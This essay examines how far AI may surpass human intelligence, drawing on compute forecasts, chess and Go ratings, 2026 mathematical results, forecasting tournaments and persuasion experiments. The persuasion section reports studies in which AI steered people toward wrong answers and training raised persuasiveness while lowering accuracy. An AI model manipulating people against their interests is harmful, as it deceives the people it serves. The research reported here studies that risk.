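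These are plausible reasons to expect that AI could exceed human intelligence, but none of them shows by how much. Differences between people, for example, show that most brains fall short of the best ones, but not how far the best ones could be surpassed. The argument about study time is partly about upbringing, since a person would also learn more with better teaching, though nobody could study all day for 30 years.

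The range of 4 to 10 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). In a comment on the paper, Davidson explained that he had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how large each would be. Other people then reviewed the results. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than in his model. Forethought also described its own calculation as a rough research note and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

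Learning efficiency is also different from ability. An AI that used a ten-millionth of the computation to learn everything a person knows would know no more than that person. It would become more capable only if its developers used the saved computation to train it further, make it larger or run more copies.

### How large training runs have become

Forethought chose 10²⁹ FLOP by assuming that GPT-6 would improve on GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 had on GPT-2. Training runs haven't grown that fast. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. In mid-2026, the largest run of known size was still xAI's Grok 4 run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

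OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that the model's training run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI) in Texas, but gives no figure in FLOP. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run used 40% of that capacity for 100 days, the total was about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of what Forethought assumed.

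An earlier estimate supports this figure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. The chips then in common use were less than half as fast as the ones assumed here.

A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is probably some years away. Epoch AI's figures show the computation used in the largest runs growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow by the remaining factor of 100 in about three years. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that site would need about 22 months to do 10²⁹ FLOP.

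Replacing 10²⁹ with 10²⁷ reduces the improvement needed to match human learning from five orders of magnitude to three, and the total from 12 to 10. The estimated headroom above the brain stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the size of any training run.

### How computation turns into ability

Suppose software does become ten million times as efficient. How much more an AI could then do depends on how ability grows with effective compute. There are three simple possibilities:

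- **Logarithmic returns:** each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability.
- **Proportional returns:** each tenfold increase multiplies ability by ten.
- **Saturating returns:** ability approaches a ceiling, and each increase adds less than the last.

A chess program can show all three at once. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should score ten times as many points. For simplicity, this example assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 points to the program's rating, though real programs gain less. The table compares the improved program with the original.

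| Computing power | Rating lead (logarithmic) | Points per opponent's point (proportional) | Share of all points (saturating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 2,800 | 10 million | 99.99999% |

The program is the same in every column, so whether returns look slow, fast or nearly exhausted can depend on the measure. To know what an improvement is worth, we have to measure a result that matters. If we care only about winning, a program that wins 99.9% of its games has almost nothing left to gain from more computing power.

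The pattern of returns also determines how fast ability would grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, logarithmic returns would add the same amount of ability each year, proportional returns would multiply ability by ten each year, and saturating returns would soon add almost nothing.

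The evidence is mixed. Larger models have improved predictably over a wide range of sizes, but letting an existing model think for longer brings smaller and smaller gains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level, but he told Kelly that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation. The chip industry provides some data on human thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

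Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated what a millionfold increase in effective compute might make possible. As Davidson and Houlden describe his estimate, there could be 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would exceed the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. If the compute requirements multiply, the extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each researcher better. So even a very large increase in efficiency might make each AI only moderately better than the best people, with most of the gain coming from having more AIs and running them faster.

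### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, in large part because digital minds can be numerous and fast. Besides the advantages described earlier, such as copying and larger working memories, digital minds can take in information much faster than people. Existing models can read several books in seconds. Digital minds can also move to a better computer, perhaps while still running, and share the changes that learning makes to their networks. All these advantages grow with more computation.

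None of these requires a better method of thinking than the brain's. Suppose AI systems never became individually more capable than people, but the cost of running them fell fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. Computation that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Companies could run millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person.

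Whether millions of such systems could do far more than one depends on the task. Copies can check different parts of a large program at the same time, so twice as many can check about twice as much. Extra copies help less when each step depends on the one before. Copies of the same system may also make the same mistakes, whereas human groups benefit from their members' different knowledge. Genewein and colleagues treat the abilities of large AI groups as an open research question.

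Much of human ability also comes from groups. A person who grew up without language, teachers or tools could do very little of what an engineer does, though their two brains would be much the same. People have become far more capable over the last few thousand years with little change in the brain. Comparing an AI with a single brain therefore sets too low a standard, because the AI would have to outperform people who have libraries, laboratories and computers. Human performance also rises as tools improve, so Genewein and colleagues fix their standard at human experts with 2010 technology.

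But the importance of culture also suggests a lot of room for improvement. If better knowledge and organisation could make the same brains so much more capable, they could do the same for AI. AI systems learn from much of what people have written, and they can pass on new discoveries faster than people can.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that small advantages can grow quickly into large ones. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they defeated. The example shows that a large difference in power doesn't require a large difference in intelligence, though not how much the conquistadors owed to better technology or planning, since they also had local allies and European diseases killed many of their opponents.

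### What thinking can't do by itself

However well an AI thinks, some problems will remain hard or impossible. The table follows Genewein and colleagues' list of fundamental limits.

| Limit | Example | What can reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light | Compact computers |
| Real time | Cells and economies change at their own pace | Accurate simulations |
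| Handling matter | Building a factory takes time and energy | More and better machines |
| Incomplete knowledge | Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere | Better instruments |
| Computational complexity | Perfect chess needs an impossibly long search | Good approximations |
| Logic | No program can tell whether every other program will stop | Solving the cases that matter |

Some of these limits make returns logarithmic. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a million times as precise extend an accurate forecast by only 20 days. Returns to exhaustive search are also logarithmic when each extra item doubles the number of possibilities, so ten million times as much computation would let the search handle only 23 more items.

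However, people rarely need a perfect answer. No computer can search every possible game of chess, but programs beat the world champion by searching a tiny fraction of them. So we often can't infer much about what an AI could do in practice from a limit on exact solutions. We would need to know which problems also lack good approximate solutions, and Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about this. For some problems, we may only be able to find out how good an approximation is by running it.

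Assumptions about how hard problems are may also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow.

The need for experiments is probably a more serious constraint. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues in The Technium that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading what scientists have already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet.

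Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a research project spends waiting for experiments, and this limits how much it can speed up the project. Suppose a project takes ten years, with two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for experiments. A mind 10,000 times as fast would cut the thinking to less than two hours, but the experiments would still take eight years, so the project would finish only 1.25 times as fast. With eight years of thinking and two years of waiting, it would finish five times as fast.

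Better thinking might raise it, though. A more capable researcher could choose more informative experiments, run several at once or replace some with simulations. How much better thinking would help depends on the field. A mathematician needs few experiments or none, while someone testing whether a drug extends human life may have to wait decades. AI could therefore far exceed people in mathematics and programming but speed up medicine much less.

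### Whether human concepts confine AI

AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be unable to go beyond human ideas. Genewein's colleague Alexander Lerchner calls this possibility the abstraction barrier. On this view, current systems are good at recombining existing human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that is trained on as much text as today's models, but whose training text contains only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an easier test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said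 no AI could yet do this.

The pre-Newtonian example is demanding, because no person could have made that leap alone either. It took generations of scientists building instruments and testing one another's ideas. A fairer comparison would give many AI systems the same opportunities to make observations and do experiments. AI can also learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself, although people supplied the rules.

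If the barrier is real, developers may need to train AI on direct observation and experiment, which would bring back the delays of the physical world. Better chips alone wouldn't remove the barrier. But large groups of fast AI systems could still do far more than people can, even if the systems used only the concepts people already have.

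## How far AI has already passed people, task by task

When a program beats the best people at a mental task, human ability at that task is below the limit of what is possible, regardless of how leaves or neurons compare with engineered designs. AI is far ahead of people at chess and Go, and in 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. At forecasting world events, it has only matched the best people.

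### Chess

Elo ratings, the chess ratings described earlier, give a player's expected score per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, has a chess rating of about 2,840, and the engine Stockfish has about 3,650 on computer rating lists. With that 810-point gap, Carlsen's expected score per game against Stockfish is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(810/400)), or 0.009. That is about one point in 100 games, such as two draws and 98 losses. The true figure could be somewhat different, because engines now earn their ratings by playing one another, and the human and computer scales may no longer match.

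In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated a perfect chess player's rating. They used an engine to measure how much players at each level lose through weak moves, then extended the trend to zero loss. They got a rating a little under 3,600, which Stockfish has since passed on its own scale. But their method treated the best moves found by an engine of that time as perfect, so it couldn't detect play better than that engine's.

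Draws are better evidence that engines are close to perfect play. When two top engines start from the normal position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of engine championships make them start from unbalanced openings. If a perfect player drew 98% of its games against Stockfish and won the other 2%, it would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating only 7 points higher than Stockfish's.

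Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that draughts (checkers) is a draw with perfect play, so we know the limit of how well it can be played. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years, so at least one person came close to perfect results without a computer.

Handicap games suggest there is more room to improve at chess than the draws imply. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) reports that when engines first beat the world champion, in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough for people to win again. Engines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, and progress has slowed only a little. In fast games, versions of the engine Leela trained for handicap play have beaten grandmasters after giving up a knight, which is worth about three pawns.

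However, winning with a handicap takes a different skill from perfect play. An engine that starts a knight down would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it did, so it has to choose moves that people are likely to answer badly. Engines could keep getting better at this even if they already almost never make a losing move from the normal starting position.

### Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones, each worth about 14 points on a board of 361. Top professionals used to guess that they would need three or four of these stones for an even chance against a perfect player.

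Top Go professionals now need a head start of two or three stones against the best programs. In 2018, Ke Jie, one of the world's top players, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite starting with two extra stones. The following year, Lee Sedol played two games with the same handicap against the Korean program HanDol and won one.

If the professionals guessed correctly, the best Go programs are within a stone or two of perfect play. But they had little evidence for their guess, because nobody had ever played an opponent much stronger than the best human players.

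Other results suggest that the ceiling is higher. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat Lee 4–1 in 2016 lost all 100 of its games against a successor in 2017. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Researchers had used another program to discover that it was vulnerable to this tactic. Even a program that easily beats professionals can therefore be far from perfect in some positions.

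### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has no equivalent of a draw. Some statements have no proof, but for those that do, the hard part is finding it.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its proof shows that a fluid's speed in these equations can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

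Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, with a great deal of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that speeds can become infinite even without an outside force.

Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how precisely we can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have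 fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans.

In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The answer is no. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, and the company's researchers confirmed it. Computers have also checked the proof.

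| Problem | Known scale | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Origin of the method disputed |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Not known | Two mathematicians working with AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Over 250,000 pages | One mathematician working with Claude |
| Invariant subspaces | Five pages | Researchers confirmed the argument |

These results show that more was possible than mathematicians had achieved, but not how much of the AI's advantage came from better thinking. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person, and each may have worked much faster than a person. A large group of good mathematicians might have done as well with the same number of hours and no need to sleep or teach.

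Having many copies probably wasn't enough, though. Each copy presumably also had to be good at mathematics, because brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

The length of the Riemann proof also suggests that volume mattered. A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs people have produced, took about 100 mathematicians and over 10,000 pages.

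The Riemann hypothesis may not have been beyond people. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing a report in The Verge, mentions a separate human-only proof of a more general version, announced the same day. If that proof is correct, AI's lead on this problem was very short.

The invariant subspace result is the best evidence of better thinking. Any specialist could have written up the five-page paper, so the hard part was finding the idea, which experts had failed to do for decades. But we don't know how many other ideas the model tried first, and a system that tests a million ordinary ideas may eventually find one that looks brilliant.

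### The claim that forecasting has a low ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks resemble chess. They think machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, which most work doesn't need. In many other areas, they think unavoidable chance limits how well anyone can perform, and people are already close to that limit.

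On this basis, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that the predictions were somewhat imprecise, because it wasn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence or impatience.

ForecastBench, one test of the forecasting prediction, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For example, a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

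Superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead of the best AI models in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The best models had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year, so the institute expected them to catch up around November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a more elaborate system had already produced results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

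By July 2026, several systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the differences could easily be due to chance, and the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it estimated how those forecasters would have done on newer questions.

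Warren Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the human forecasts are old and that today's models answer completely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, but his objection is fair. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some models may copy the market prices they receive with the questions. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

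Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's forecasters with market prices. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market. The market questions therefore give little evidence that either AI or people can add much to the information already in market prices.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Its ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The score is based on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

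score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) gives the results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

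In mid-2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A year later, the difference was 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI. People took the top two places in the spring of 2026 and a bot came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In late August, a bot was leading the summer competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best forecasters, though he had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. He works with the company behind the bot that came third.

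By the end of 2026, AI had matched trained people at forecasting but had not clearly outperformed them, so the prediction about forecasting had not failed. This is only weak support for a low ceiling, because a system that is about to overtake people also has to match them first, and two tournaments are too few to show whether progress has stopped.

### How much better a forecaster could be

Alexander thinks AI has about a 70% chance of going well beyond the best human forecasters. The case that forecasts can't get much more accurate rests partly on a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, coauthored by Daniel Reeves. It found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models, perhaps because little other information would have helped.

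Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, do 0.13 better than that baseline.

To estimate the ceiling, Alexander considers three possible sizes for AI's eventual lead over the best people. For each, he takes an event that does happen and that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%, and calculates the probability the AI would typically give it. The last column converts that probability to the Metaculus score.

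| Assumed size of AI's lead | AI's forecast | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 54% | 8 |
| Lead of a star team over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 11 |
| Three pawns in chess | 62% | 22 |

These guesses are rough, especially the comparison with chess, but they make the disagreement testable. The margin of error in the spring tournament was about 3.6 points either way, so an 8-point lead would probably show up within a single season. The real lead would be smaller on easy questions, where the professionals are already confident and correct.

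A small improvement in forecasting could still matter a great deal. An investor who consistently knew when a market at 50% should be at 54% could make a lot of money. Alexander also expects a better forecaster to be better at noticing which questions to ask, a skill that no tournament measures.

### Persuasion

In several experiments from 2025, AI was at least as persuasive as people, but few of them tested whether it could persuade people against their own interests. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. However, participants lost nothing by changing their opinions.

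Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction. They paid 1,242 Americans to take part in an online quiz in which a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn a bonus for persuading them. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than human persuaders'. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 points and human persuaders reduced it by about 8.

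The people who believed Claude's wrong answers therefore acted against their financial interests, but they did so unknowingly and the sums were small. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised tests in which participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, because we can learn little from them about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

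Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could become more persuasive, using 19 language models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, so the original models were not as persuasive as AI can be. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that both of their predictions have failed or soon will, and compares them to past doubts about chess programs. That conclusion seems premature for forecasting. The evidence on persuasion already counts against a ceiling near the level of ordinary people, but not yet against one near the level of the best professionals.

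### What limits performance

Different tasks have different limits on how much a better mind can improve results. The table gives the main limit for each task, though most have more than one.

| Task | AI compared with the best people | Main limit | Room above today's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, normal start | Far ahead | Rules: good defence draws | Very little |
| Go | Two or three stones ahead | Difficulty of search | Some, amount unknown |
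| Mathematical proof | Ahead on some famous problems | Difficulty of search | Unknown, possibly very large |
| Geopolitical forecasting | About equal | Chance and available data | Probably modest |
| Persuasion | Ahead of ordinary people | Data about listeners, and their own interests | Unknown |
| Open-ended research | Behind | Available data | At least up to the human level |

Chance firmly limits forecasting only on some questions. Nobody could predict a fair coin toss by thinking harder, but Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics extremely well could almost know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. On a question like that, forecasters would be limited by their understanding, and people could be much further from the best possible forecast than they are on next month's elections.

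The mathematical results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that chess is a special case. Mathematics is real work, and searching quickly through many ideas seems to help there too. They could reply that AI should be compared with people who use AI, since they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. The Riemann proof fits that view, because a mathematician worked with Claude throughout. The invariant subspace result fits it less well, because people seem to have contributed little beyond checking the argument.

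In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

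The divide probably exists because a quick, reliable check provides almost unlimited training data. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and a proof checker can test huge numbers of attempted proofs. Nobody can check as quickly whether a research question was worth asking, so developers have far fewer examples of good judgement to train on. AI's clearest victories over people therefore come from an unusual group of tasks. They are strong evidence that AI can go well beyond human ability in those tasks, but we can't assume that it can go equally far in management, politics or choosing what to study.
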